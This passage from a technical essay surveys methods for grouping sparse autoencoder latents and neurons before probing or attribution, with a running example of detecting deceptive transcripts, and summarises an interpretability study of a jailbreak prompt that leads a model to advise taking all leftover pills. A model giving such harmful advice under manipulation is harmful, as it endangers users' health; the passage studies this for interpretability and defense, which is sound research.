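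Grouping features by their descriptions depends on the quality of those descriptions. It would have misplaced the best latent from the French "living room" test, because that latent's description was about laboratory equipment. A description of the "starts with S" latent wouldn't mention that the latent doesn't fire on "short". The researcher should choose her phrases before she reads the labelled transcripts. If she picks "invented sources" because several of the deceptive transcripts contain one, she has used the labels to form the group.

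Cao and colleagues couldn't run the language-model method on sets of 200 latents because the material no longer fitted in the model's context window. To sort 16,384 latents, a researcher would have to choose the categories first and then assign latents to them in batches.

In vision models, rotating and mirroring images is another way to find related features that don't fire together, such as separate features for the same curve at different angles. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of an SAE to predict a vision model's activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of an image from its activation for the original. The similarity between two features is their highest cosine similarity over all these rotations and reflections, so curve features at every angle end up in one family.

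The families looked more distinct in a plot than those from an ordinary SAE, but Gorton gives no numerical score and studied only one layer of one model. A similar method for language might compare latents across translations, which could group an English "living room" latent with a French one. It would require transformations that leave the concept unchanged, and it isn't obvious what these would be for deception.

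### Merging a group into one number

The researcher can average the latents in a group, add them up, take the largest, or keep one and drop the rest. The two worked examples show how much this choice matters.

| Merging rule | Ten correlated features: correlation with the shared factor | Ten deception latents: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average or sum | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| One representative | 0.55 | 0.55 |

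The first column assumes Gaussian features. The maximum does worse than the average there because it depends mostly on whichever feature has the largest noise. For latents that never fire together, the maximum and the sum are equal. A single representative does badly in both cases and makes sense only for near duplicates. If the ten features correlated with each other at 0.9 instead of 0.3, any one of them would correlate with the shared factor at 0.95, and their average would at 0.99.

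A group's sum and average differ only by a constant factor, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the researcher rescales all group values to the same standard deviation, as she would with single latents.

Scale matters more inside a group, where one latent with large values can dominate the others. In the selection example, the loud latent has an AUC of 0.61 and the clean latent has an AUC of 0.95. Their plain sum has an AUC of only 0.66 because the loud latent's variation outweighs the clean one's. If the researcher first divides each latent by its average value when it fires, which she can measure on unlabelled text, the sum reaches 0.96. The same correction keeps the "short" latent, which fires about five times as strongly as the main "starts with S" latent, from dominating their group.

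### Opposite effects in one group

Merging features destroys the signal when features in the same group have opposite effects. Suppose a language model creates a category for expressions of certainty and puts two latents in it, one for confident claims and one for hedges such as "I may be wrong". The first fires on 12 deceptive transcripts and 2 honest ones, and the second fires on 2 deceptive transcripts and 12 honest ones. The two never fire on the same transcript, so the merged category fires on 14 deceptive transcripts and 14 honest ones.

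Each latent alone gives an AUC of 0.75, with a negative weight for the hedging latent, and a probe that weights them separately reaches 0.83. But their sum fires on 14 transcripts in each class, so its AUC is 0.50. Once they are summed, no later step can recover the difference, even with more labels.

Bühlmann and colleagues give a formula for the loss. Suppose the groups are independent of each other, all features have variance 1, and every pair within a group correlates at ρ. If β_j is the true weight of feature j and β̄ is the average weight in its group, replacing the group by its average loses signal of variance

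(1 − ρ) × Σ (β_j − β̄)².

The total over all groups is the lost signal b² in the earlier formula for a probe's error. For two features with weights of +1 and −1, the loss is 2.0 if they are uncorrelated and 0.2 if they correlate at 0.9. Averaging the features removes all of the signal in both cases, but the correlated features have less signal to begin with because their values differ less.

Correlation clustering is fairly safe against cancellation, but sorting by description is not, because opposites are often about the same subject. The researcher can reduce the risk from antonyms such as "confident" and "hesitant" by telling the language model to put them in separate categories. This instruction doesn't use her labels, whereas splitting a group after seeing which latents go with deception would use them.

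### Lasso on clusters

With more groups than labels, the researcher still needs a penalty or a way to select groups. The lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) does both, but it often keeps only one of several correlated features. Bühlmann and colleagues address this by clustering the features first.

One clustering method starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest canonical correlation. Canonical correlation is the largest correlation between any weighted combination of features from one group and any weighted combination from the other. Merging stops when no two groups correlate above a chosen threshold. The result is provably the finest grouping that satisfies the threshold.

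They then propose two ways to fit the model:

- The *cluster representative lasso* averages the features in each group and fits a lasso to the averages.
- The *cluster group lasso* gives every feature its own weight but penalises each group as a whole. The penalty for a group of m features is proportional to √m times the size of the group's total contribution to the predictions. As a result, a group's weights are either all zero or all non-zero.

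The representative lasso works well when the features in each group are strongly correlated and have effects in the same direction. It can also work when only one feature in each group matters, if the others are close copies of it or the group is large enough for their differences to average out. A group may contain more features than there are examples. Many small effects can add up to a detectable one. For example, if ten features each have a true weight of 0.1 and their pairwise correlations are 0.3, their average has a weight of 0.61 after rescaling to variance 1.

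The group lasso avoids cancellation because it can give two features in a group opposite weights. However, it isn't suitable for groups with more features than there are examples, so with 40 transcripts it could handle groups of ten latents but not groups of several hundred. It is also inefficient if only a few features in a large group matter, since it has to estimate weights for all of them.

Bühlmann and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with 100 examples and 1,000 features, 20 of which affected the outcome. The features were in blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 between features in the same block. The table shows the average squared error on new data at the lower noise level, where noise accounts for 9 of the error.

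| Where the 20 relevant features were | Lasso | Cluster representative lasso | Cluster group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in two blocks | 11.9 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Two in each of ten blocks | 16.2 | 15.6 | 37.1 |

The lasso and the representative lasso differed by less than the typical variation between runs, so clustering did not clearly improve prediction. Reversing the effects of half the relevant features did not noticeably harm the representative lasso, as the formula would suggest for such tight blocks. But both cluster methods were clearly better than the lasso at finding the relevant features in these simulations. This matters more for an attribution, where the goal is to identify the right features, than for a probe, which only has to predict.

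Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, reverse the first two steps to save computing time. They run a lasso on the features, add any others that correlate strongly with the selected ones, and cluster only this smaller set. Their guarantee requires the first lasso to find the relevant features. With 40 labels and 16,384 latents, the lasso would often select noise latents, and the next step would add their correlated neighbours. The method would also miss most of the ten deception latents, because finding one does not bring in the other nine. Clustering first is therefore safer for a small labelled sample.

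### How many groups

When labels are scarce, using fewer groups reduces the risk of finding chance patterns. But it also makes the groups larger, and a concept's latents can be hard to detect among unrelated ones.

This example uses the same ten correlated features, whose shared factor correlates with deception at 0.7. The researcher divides 16,384 features into groups of equal size, and the ten always end up together. Any other features in their group are independent noise with the same variance. The table shows the correlation between that group's average and the label, alongside the largest correlation that noise groups would reach on 40 transcripts, by the rough formula used earlier.

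| Features per group | Number of groups | Correlation of the concept's group with the label | Largest chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1,638 | **0.63** | 0.56 |
| 20 | 819 | **0.56** | 0.53 |
| 100 | 164 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 328 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The concept's group stands out only when it contains few features besides the ten. Most of the benefit comes from the signal rising from 0.38 to 0.63. Having fewer candidates lowers the chance maximum only from 0.62 to 0.56. If the group contains more than 63 unrelated features, as it does with 50 groups, its average is a worse detector than any one of the ten features.

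The ten deception latents have the same problem when they are grouped with 318 others that fire at the average rate of 2.5%. About eight of the others fire on each transcript, give or take three. One more firing on each deceptive transcript is hard to detect against that variation, so the AUC of the sum falls from 1.00 to about 0.60. Taking the maximum wouldn't help, because almost every transcript activates at least one latent in the group.

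The best group size therefore depends on how many latents share a concept, which varies by concept. A similarity threshold accommodates this variation better than a fixed number of groups, since it allows some groups to be large and leaves many latents on their own. Cao and colleagues also suggest leaving a latent ungrouped if it is nearly as close to another group as to its own.

Automatic rules for setting the threshold can fail badly. A common rule stops merging just before the largest jump in the distance between merged groups. When Bühlmann and colleagues tried it on measurements of 1,000 genes in 71 bacterial samples, with a simulated outcome, the rule put a large share of the genes into a single cluster. In one setting, the representative lasso then had a prediction error of 39.0, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary lasso.

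Their own rule picks the grouping with the lowest maximum canonical correlation between groups. It avoided the giant cluster and reduced the error to 2.5, the same as without clustering. However, the canonical correlation between two groups generally equals 1 once they together contain more features than there are examples, so the researcher would need thousands of unlabelled activations to use this rule on SAE latents.

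They also suggest using cross-validation to choose the largest groups whose performance is still close to the best. The candidates should always include the ordinary lasso, so that not grouping the features remains an option. As with the number of principal components, a researcher with 40 labels should compare only two or three options.

### Many random groupings

Instead of choosing one grouping, the researcher can train on many. Aydöre, Thirion and Varoquaux (2019), in *Feature Grouping as a Stochastic Regularizer for High-Dimensional Structured Data*, developed this approach for brain imaging, where a scan has hundreds of thousands of measurements and most studies have only hundreds of scans. It works as follows:

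1. Draw 50 training examples at random and cluster the features on these examples, without using the labels. Repeat this to get 100 different groupings. The number of groups is 10% of the number of features.
2. At each training step, pick one of the groupings at random. Add up the features in each group and divide by the square root of the group's size.
3. Compute how the weights on the group values should change, and pass each change back to all the features in the group.
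4. After training, discard the groupings. The model has one weight for each original feature.

Two features that share a group in most of the groupings get similar weights. Features that often move between groups get an additional penalty. The boundaries of any one grouping matter less, and features in the same group can still have different final weights.

The main small-sample test used brain scans from 500 people. The task was to identify which of 20 mental contrasts a scan showed, based on 270,806 measurements. With few training scans, random groupings clearly outperformed an L2 penalty and dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training. The advantage disappeared as the number of scans approached the full 7,785. Aydöre and colleagues plot these results as a curve but don't give the accuracies.

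They do give figures for a test with added noise, which used a smaller version of the brain data (3,052 training scans) and a set of face photographs (268 training images). The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression.

| Data | Added noise | Better of L2 penalty and dropout | Random groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | None | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Brain scans | Medium | 80.0% | 84.2% |
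| Brain scans | High | 72.1% | 77.9% |
| Faces | None | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Faces | Medium | 52.2% | 80.0% |
| Faces | High | 24.6% | 64.6% |

Grouping made a large difference when noise was added and none otherwise. The comparison favors the baselines in one respect, because the table reports their best result over all settings. But the added noise was independent for every pixel or measurement, which favors grouping because averaging removes that kind of noise.

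In both datasets, neighbouring pixels or points in the brain also usually carry similar signals, and the clustering merged only neighbours. SAE latents lack this spatial structure. Aydöre and colleagues note that their method works with any clustering algorithm, so a researcher could group correlated latents instead. Whether the small-sample gain would carry over to latents depends on how much of their noise is independent, which the brain results can't establish.

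### One neuron per cluster in BERT

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, published before SAEs became common, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied correlation clustering to BERT, an early language model with 9,984 neurons across 13 layers. They clustered the neurons by the absolute correlation of their activations, kept one random neuron from each cluster, and trained linear classifiers on those neurons. The classifiers covered eleven tasks, from tagging parts of speech to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

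The paper's preferred threshold kept 1,488 neurons on average, or 15%, and gave an average accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for all neurons. A looser threshold that kept 659 neurons lowered accuracy to 72.5%. The paper reports that XLNet, a similar model, could lose 92% of its neurons, but that figure covers only the four word-labelling tasks. Over all eleven tasks, the share is 85%, as for BERT.

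The result shows that many neurons in these models carry overlapping information. It provides little evidence about overfitting, because the training sets were large. The smallest had 2,490 sentence pairs, and the word-labelling tasks had about 150,000 words each. For the sentence tasks, Dalvi and colleagues took activations from models they had already fine-tuned on the same task, which makes the signal easier to find. The comparison with the full set also doesn't show whether clustering was necessary, since 1,488 neurons picked at random might have done almost as well.

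### Grouped latents with few labels

The most relevant experiment would group SAE latents without labels, fit a probe to the groups using a few dozen labelled examples, and compare it with a penalised probe on the full activation. A brief search found no such studies from 2025 or 2026. The case for grouping latents therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on results from other kinds of data.

Existing SAE experiments offer some indirect evidence that grouping could help. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes kept improving as they used more latents, and grouping could save such a probe from learning a separate weight for each. But the probes could have improved in the same way if the latents affected the prediction in different directions, and merging those latents would make the probe worse.

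A narrower SAE is another baseline for such an experiment, because one of its latents may represent what a wider SAE splits across several. Tyagi and Heimersheim got better spam results with the narrower of two SAEs, which is weak evidence for this. If grouping a wide SAE's latents did no better than using a narrow SAE, the researcher could skip the clustering and use the narrow one.

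## Grouping before attribution

Some attribution methods compute each score directly from the network's gradients. Others run the network many times with parts removed and fit a simple model to the results. Grouping the features first can turn a fitted score from noise into a usable estimate, but it changes only the level of detail in a gradient score.

### Scores that add up

The usual gradient score multiplies a latent's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that latent. This gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the latent were set to zero. A group's score is the derivative of the output with respect to a shared scaling factor on all its members, which equals the sum of their individual scores. Grouping the latents before or after the calculation therefore gives the same group scores.

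Summing the scores in a group can hide opposing contributions. If three latents in a group have scores of +3.0, −2.8 and +0.1, they sum to +0.3, so an important group looks irrelevant. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, here +3.1 and −2.8, avoids this.

Summing scores can also count the same influence twice when a group spans several layers. If a neuron raises the output by 2, but only by activating a later neuron, both neurons get a score of 2. The sum is 4, but removing both neurons would lower the output by only 2. Within one layer, the scores of all activation entries, across all positions, can add up exactly to the output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) achieves this with a modified gradient that treats each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier.

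Chance differences are a risk only when the researcher compares scores between her deceptive and honest transcripts. In that case, grouping helps as it does for a probe.

### Scores fitted to ablation runs

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates how a network responds when parts of its input or activations are missing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use one to find which sentences in a document led a language model to its response:

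1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Remove a random subset of them, keeping each with probability one half, and record how probable the original response still is. Repeat this for a chosen number of runs.
3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a lasso with one yes-or-no input per sentence.
4. Use the fitted weights as the attribution scores.

Here, n is the number of runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. With few runs, the lasso predicted the effects of unseen removals better than least squares did, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences.

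Each sentence is already a group of tokens. *ContextCite* follows earlier methods such as LIME, which removes patches of similar neighbouring pixels from images instead of single pixels. Afchar and Hennequin (2020), in *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, group the inputs of a music recommender into categories such as a listener's past actions and a song's properties. They note that n separate inputs allow 2ⁿ masks, far too many to consider. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the same lasso procedure for attributing a response to individual tokens, again with fewer runs than inputs.

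To see what grouping changes, suppose the researcher wants to explain one lie in one transcript. There are 1,000 active latents, and she can do 100 runs. Ten of the latents each raise the log-odds of the lie by 0.3, and the others have no effect. Interactions that a linear surrogate can't capture act as noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A regression with 1,000 weights has no unique solution on 100 runs. She could instead remove a random half of the latents in each run and score each latent by the difference between the average result when it is present and the average when it is absent. Or she could sort the latents into 20 groups of 50, remove whole groups at random, and fit one weight per group by least squares. The table assumes that all ten useful latents end up in one group.

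| Method | True effect | Standard error | Typical largest score from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove single latents and score each one | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Remove single latents, then add up the scores in each group | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Remove whole groups and fit one weight per group | 3.0 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Only the last method, removing whole groups, reliably finds the effect. It switches all ten useful latents on or off together, which moves the log-odds by 3. When the runs remove latents individually, about five of the ten are present each time, so the output varies little. Adding up the individual scores afterwards doesn't work because it also adds up the errors of 50 separate estimates.

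The gain depends on the grouping. If the ten latents were in ten different groups, each group would have an effect of 0.3, which is smaller than the typical noise maximum. If five of them raised the log-odds and five lowered them, the group's effect would be zero, and more runs wouldn't help. If a single latent had the whole effect of 3, she wouldn't need groups, because its score would stand out against a noise maximum of about 1.2 and a lasso would probably find it with fewer runs.

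Scoring the groups first, and then the latents within the best groups, can reduce the loss of detail. *AttriBoT* (2024) calls this hierarchical attribution and reports that keeping fewer groups makes it faster but less faithful. A group whose members' effects cancel out would still be dropped in the first stage.

Model runs usually cost less than labels, so she can also test a grouping on new runs. To evaluate scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove sentences at random, add up the scores of those that remain, and measure how well these totals predict the ranking of the actual results. If the new runs remove single latents, the same test would show how much the grouping has lost.

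### Shapley values for groups

A Shapley value is another way of dividing an output among features. It averages the change from adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. SHAP, a widely used method, can estimate these values by fitting a weighted regression to ablation runs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the definition directly to groups. If v(T) is the expected output when only the groups in T are known, and there are G groups in total, the value of group g is

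φ(g) = Σ over T without g of |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! / G! × [v(T with g) − v(T)].

The group values keep the standard properties. They add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output, groups that always contribute equally get the same value, and a group that contributes nothing gets zero.

An exact calculation needs v for every subset of groups. That is 32 subsets for five groups and about a million for 20, so with 100 runs the researcher could do it for at most six groups. It is impossible with 1,000 separate latents.

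A group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' Shapley values. Suppose an output of 1 requires three latents, two for the city and one for the word "capital". Each latent alone has a value of 1/3, so the city latents sum to 2/3. If the two city latents are instead treated as one group, that group and "capital" each get 1/2. If a wider SAE split the city into nine latents, all of them necessary, their values would sum to 9/10, but the group's value would still be 1/2.

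Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. If v is computed by setting latents to zero, the groups don't need to be independent. Grouping keeps an arbitrary number of latents per concept from affecting the values, but the values still depend on where the researcher draws the group boundaries. For example, splitting the city latents into two groups would give each of the three groups 1/3. Jullum and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings because no standard one exists.

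### Components instead of categories

Matrix factorisation produces overlapping groups, so a latent can belong to several of them. Non-negative matrix factorisation takes a table of activations, with one row per position and one column per latent, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One table gives the weight of each latent in each component, and the other gives the strength of each component at each position. The researcher could compute 20 components from unlabelled text, remove random subsets of them in her 100 runs, and fit a surrogate with one weight per component. A component can still combine latents that have opposite effects on the output.

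Factorising after the attribution makes an explanation easier to read, but it can't reduce the number of runs because the attribution is already complete. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) explain an image classifier's decisions with a method that produces about 8,000 attribution maps per image, one per neuron. They keep the maps with the most total attribution and factorise them into ten. The ten maps matched regions marking the features experts use to identify birds only slightly less well than the larger set did. They contrast their approach with deep feature factorisation, an earlier method that factorises the activations themselves and finds parts shared across images, such as heads and legs.

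### Attribution profiles in ADAG

In an attribution graph, the nodes are features that contributed to an output, and the edges show how they influenced each other. Researchers usually merge related nodes into "supernodes" by hand, which can take an hour or two per graph. ADAG automates this work. Arora and colleagues use it mainly on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which are the units in the layers between the model's attention steps.

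ADAG first keeps the neurons whose gradient score exceeds 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens. It then gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt, consisting of two lists:

- The *input attribution* records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation.
- The *output contribution* records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the likely next tokens.

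These profiles include effects that do not appear in the usual evidence. Beyond the model's first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain why a neuron fired.

For two neurons in one prompt, let a be the cosine similarity of their input attributions and c the cosine similarity of their output contributions, with negative values replaced by zero. Their similarity is the harmonic mean

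2ac / (a + c),

averaged over all prompts where both neurons appear. If either a or c is zero, the result is zero. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens (a = 0.9) but push the output in opposite directions (a cosine of −0.8, so c = 0) therefore have no similarity. The similarity is also zero if two neurons never appear in the same prompt, so ADAG would miss the ten deception latents from the earlier example, as correlation clustering does.

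Spectral clustering turns the similarities into groups. With S as the table of similarities and D as a diagonal table of its row sums, the method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron k coordinates that place strongly connected neurons close together, and k-means clustering divides them into k groups. Arora and colleagues choose k by hand.

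Several methods were compared on questions about state capitals. Two neurons in the same group count as opposed only if they have opposite signs for every recorded output. The last column gives the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, which measures how unequal the sizes are.

| Method | Opposed pairs, 16 groups | Opposed pairs, 64 groups | Inequality of sizes, 16 groups |
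|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | **0.1%** | **0.0%** | 0.34 |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| ADAG without the division by row sums | 1.3% | 11.7% | 1.91 |
| k-means on joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 |
| Ward clustering on joined profiles | 14.6% | 12.4% | 3.28 |
| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 |

The improvement over the simpler methods is large, but it doesn't come mainly from the harmonic mean, since an ordinary mean also keeps opposed pairs rare. The simpler methods failed partly because their group sizes were so uneven. With 16 groups, the inequality can't exceed about 4, its value when one group contains everything. At 3.81, nearly all the neurons must be in one group, so 20.2% is probably close to the share of opposed pairs among all neurons. The count also ignores neurons that oppose each other on only some outputs.

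Groups can overlap even when cancellation is low. ADAG's silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when groups overlap, was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. The data therefore provide little guidance on how many groups to use.

ADAG also writes a description of each group and scores the description by how well a second language model can use it to predict the group's profile. On eight hand-made groups, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, ADAG's figures use the highest-scoring of 20 descriptions, which favours the automatic method.

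### State capitals and a jailbreak

Earlier researchers had worked out by hand that models answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first retrieving Texas and then its capital. With k = 64, ADAG found groups that fit this account. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the group for the first word of a capital city changed the answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most other groups had little effect.

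The groups helped to explain an error as well as a correct answer. On the equivalent question about Georgia, the model wrongly ranked "Georgia" above "Atlanta". Removing the group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, at 43.6% against 34.0%.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets the model to give dangerous medical advice. A user in a hurry complains of "ridiculous" advice and has five pills left over, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. They ran ADAG on 150 reworded versions of the prompt and formed 20 groups without using the versions' success rates. They then set each group to zero or doubled it in the original prompt and sampled 50 responses each time. With no group changed, 28% of the responses were harmful.

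| Group's label | Neurons | Harmful, group set to zero | Harmful, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups support the method well. Their attribution scores correlated with the success rates of the reworded prompts at −0.70 and +0.71. By the rough formula used earlier, the best of 20 noise groups would reach a correlation of only about 0.20 with 150 independent prompts. Both groups also changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, although 21% of the responses were incoherent when the first group was set to zero.

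The labels were less reliable, though a group with a misleading label can still be useful for interventions. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although its label suggested they would become more common. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful answers instead of lowering it.

### Sensitivity to marginal choices

Another problem with graphs built from SAE latents is that small changes can alter which latents they include. A TopK SAE keeps the k latents with the largest encoder scores at each position and sets the rest to zero. Attribution graphs are usually built on the assumption that an intervention at one layer doesn't change which latents the next layer keeps.

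In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set single latents to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers of Pythia models. This changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values.

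On one pair, the graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to all the encoder scores and selected the top k again, which reduced the error to 0.121. For a pair of SAEs that keep every latent with a positive score, the usual graph's error was only 0.075. The problem therefore comes mainly from TopK selection, and it doesn't affect ADAG's neurons.

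The corrected latent values were more accurate but gave worse predictions of the model's output. On a subject-verb agreement test, the average error was 0.285 with the corrected values, 0.146 with the usual graph's values and 0.237 when predicting no change. Latents that abruptly switch on or off exaggerate the change in the activation, and an opposite change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. The list of active latents can therefore be unstable even when the output changes little.

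This favors working with groups, because when a similar latent replaces another, their group's total should change less than either latent does. Li didn't test groups directly, but a comparison of SAEs trained from different random seeds also suggests that grouping helps. Matching latents one to one reproduced 22% of another SAE's graph, measured by squared size, while matching each latent to a combination of several reproduced 57%.

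Grouping doesn't make gradient scores accurate for large interventions. When Li removed 16 latents together, the usual graph's error was 0.551 on one set of SAEs, and selecting again only reduced it to 0.458. To find the effect of removing a whole group, the researcher should run the model without it.

### Compressing circuits

The transport distance that Cao and colleagues used to group latents also works on larger graphs. They merged 200 nodes into 20 supernodes and scored the groups with the same caption test. They report 64% accuracy on Gemma-2-2B and 74% on GPT-2 with transport distance, compared with 62% and 72% for the distance between decoder directions. Grouping nodes by their attribution to one another did worse, at 53% and 65%.

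That result is compatible with ADAG, because a caption test gives higher scores to nodes that share a meaning, while ADAG groups neurons with the same causes and effects. Similar effects matter more for attribution. Merging latents that share a topic but have opposite effects would make the compressed circuit easy to caption, but the circuit would explain the output incorrectly.

Cao and colleagues also compressed many circuits for similar tasks and looked for latents that were repeatedly grouped together. In circuits that continue number sequences, one such group detected opening brackets and another recognised repeated patterns. Repetition across circuits is better evidence for a group than a single convincing graph, because an accidental grouping is less likely to recur.

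### Groups that impose a story

Someone who names the groups may find the explanation they expected, especially with few examples, when almost any set of features will fit some story. A graph of named supernodes also looks more complete than it is. For the Dallas question, a published hand-made graph places 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, calculate that only 30% of the influence from the input to the answer passes through those features. Their own eight groups contain 458 features and carry 53% of that influence.

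Automatic naming can have the same bias. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model is given the prompt and the likely answers, and sorts features by their descriptions. It is instructed to produce a "cohesive" graph and to drop groups unconnected to the prompt's reasoning or the answer, so a coherent result is partly due to the instructions.

The evaluation in that study also favours the automatic groups. A judge picked a group's true member from ten descriptions 93% of the time for automatic groups, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. But the nine wrong options came from features left out of every group. The language model had already set aside features that seemed irrelevant, whereas people had grouped only about 34 features per graph and probably left out many that would have fitted. When the model grouped only the 50 most influential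 features, its groups scored 81%. On a second test, which used example texts instead of descriptions, human and automatic groups scored about the same.

Other results suggest that such groups play a real role in how the model reaches its answer. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues' method found a group for the unstated state or country. Setting that group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

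Birardi and Paulo provide stronger evidence because they compared their groups with controls. They grouped features by their responses to four or five short test prompts, then suppressed the groups for one US state and amplified those for another. The answer switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. It switched in 0.7% of pairs when they used random features matched in number and layer, and in 4.2% when they used the most influential features, matched in total influence. For painters' first names, the success rate was only 18.9%, against 1.1% and 7.1% for the controls. They set the grouping rules by hand on pilot examples and did not measure how much the results depend on those rules.

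The earlier advice to choose categories before reading the labelled transcripts also applies to attributions. If a researcher with 40 transcripts tries ten sets of 20 groups and reports the best, she has compared up to 200 candidates, and the largest correlation that typically arises by chance rises from 0.37 for one set to 0.48. She should report how many groupings she tried and how much of the total attribution falls outside the named groups.

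## Estimating performance without leaking labels

Cross-validation can estimate how well the researcher's final probe will work on new transcripts without a separate test set. She divides the 40 transcripts into, for example, five folds of eight, trains on four folds and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. The estimate can be badly wrong if the test transcripts influenced the training in any way, a problem known as leakage. To prevent it, in each round she must repeat every step that uses the labels, with only that round's training transcripts.

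### Selecting features before splitting

Suppose she ranks the latents by class difference on all 40 transcripts and then cross-validates a probe on the top 16. This breaks the rule, because she has already used every test transcript to choose the latents.

A standard textbook simulation has 50 examples in two equal classes and 5,000 features of pure noise, so any classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The analyst picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 examples. She then cross-validates a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest neighbour. Over 50 repetitions, the average estimated error is 3%. In ten randomly chosen examples, the selected features still correlate with the labels at about 0.28 on average. If she selects the features without those ten examples, the average correlation is about zero, as expected for noise.

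The researcher has fewer examples and more features. If she cross-validated a probe on the best 16 noise latents from the earlier selection example, she would get an AUC close to 1, even though the true AUC is 0.5.

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) is the standard reference for this mistake. Earlier work had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue samples almost perfectly. The paper re-examined two of the datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and one with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. Selecting three genes using all the samples and then cross-validating gave an error of 6.5% for colon and 0% for leukaemia. Repeating the selection in each training fold gave about 15% and 5%, even with more genes. The corrected figures are probably still slightly optimistic, because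 the paper first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes.

In the corrected results, selection also did little to improve accuracy. With another classifier, the error stayed about the same as they removed genes, then rose sharply below about 64 genes. They warn that selecting on different training folds will generally give sets with only a few genes in common. The researcher should expect similarly little overlap between her sets of selected latents, and can use the amount of overlap to judge how far to trust any one list.

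### Label-free steps and revised groups

Principal components or groups computed from separate unlabelled conversations cannot leak information about the test transcripts, so she needs to compute them only once. If she computes them from the 40 transcripts instead, the test activations influence the reduction even though the labels don't.

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing all the data before cross-validation can bias the error estimate in either direction, even without using labels, although textbooks often describe this as harmless. In one example, the data fall into equally common categories, each with its own outcome. The analyst merges all categories that appear only once into a "rare" group and predicts the overall average for that group. With 20 categories, 20 training examples and one test example,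 the paper's formulas give a true error of 0.72, where 1 is the error of always predicting the average. The cross-validation estimate is 0.36. It is lower because the test example counts towards its own category's total and can lift that category out of the rare group, which a new example cannot do. Dropping latents that fire on fewer than two of the 40 transcripts could have a similar effect.

In another example, the analyst keeps the features with the highest variance, and cross-validation overestimates the error. The selection favours features that happen to take extreme values on the test examples, which magnifies the effect of any mistake in their weights. In some of the simulations, the analyst would have rejected a useful model because it appeared to do worse than predicting the average.

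In these examples, the bias fades as the number of training examples grows. In a simple version of the high-variance example, the bias grows in proportion to the ratio of features to training examples when there are very many features. The researcher has about 410 latents for each transcript, so she should either run the step on separate unlabelled data or repeat it in each training fold.

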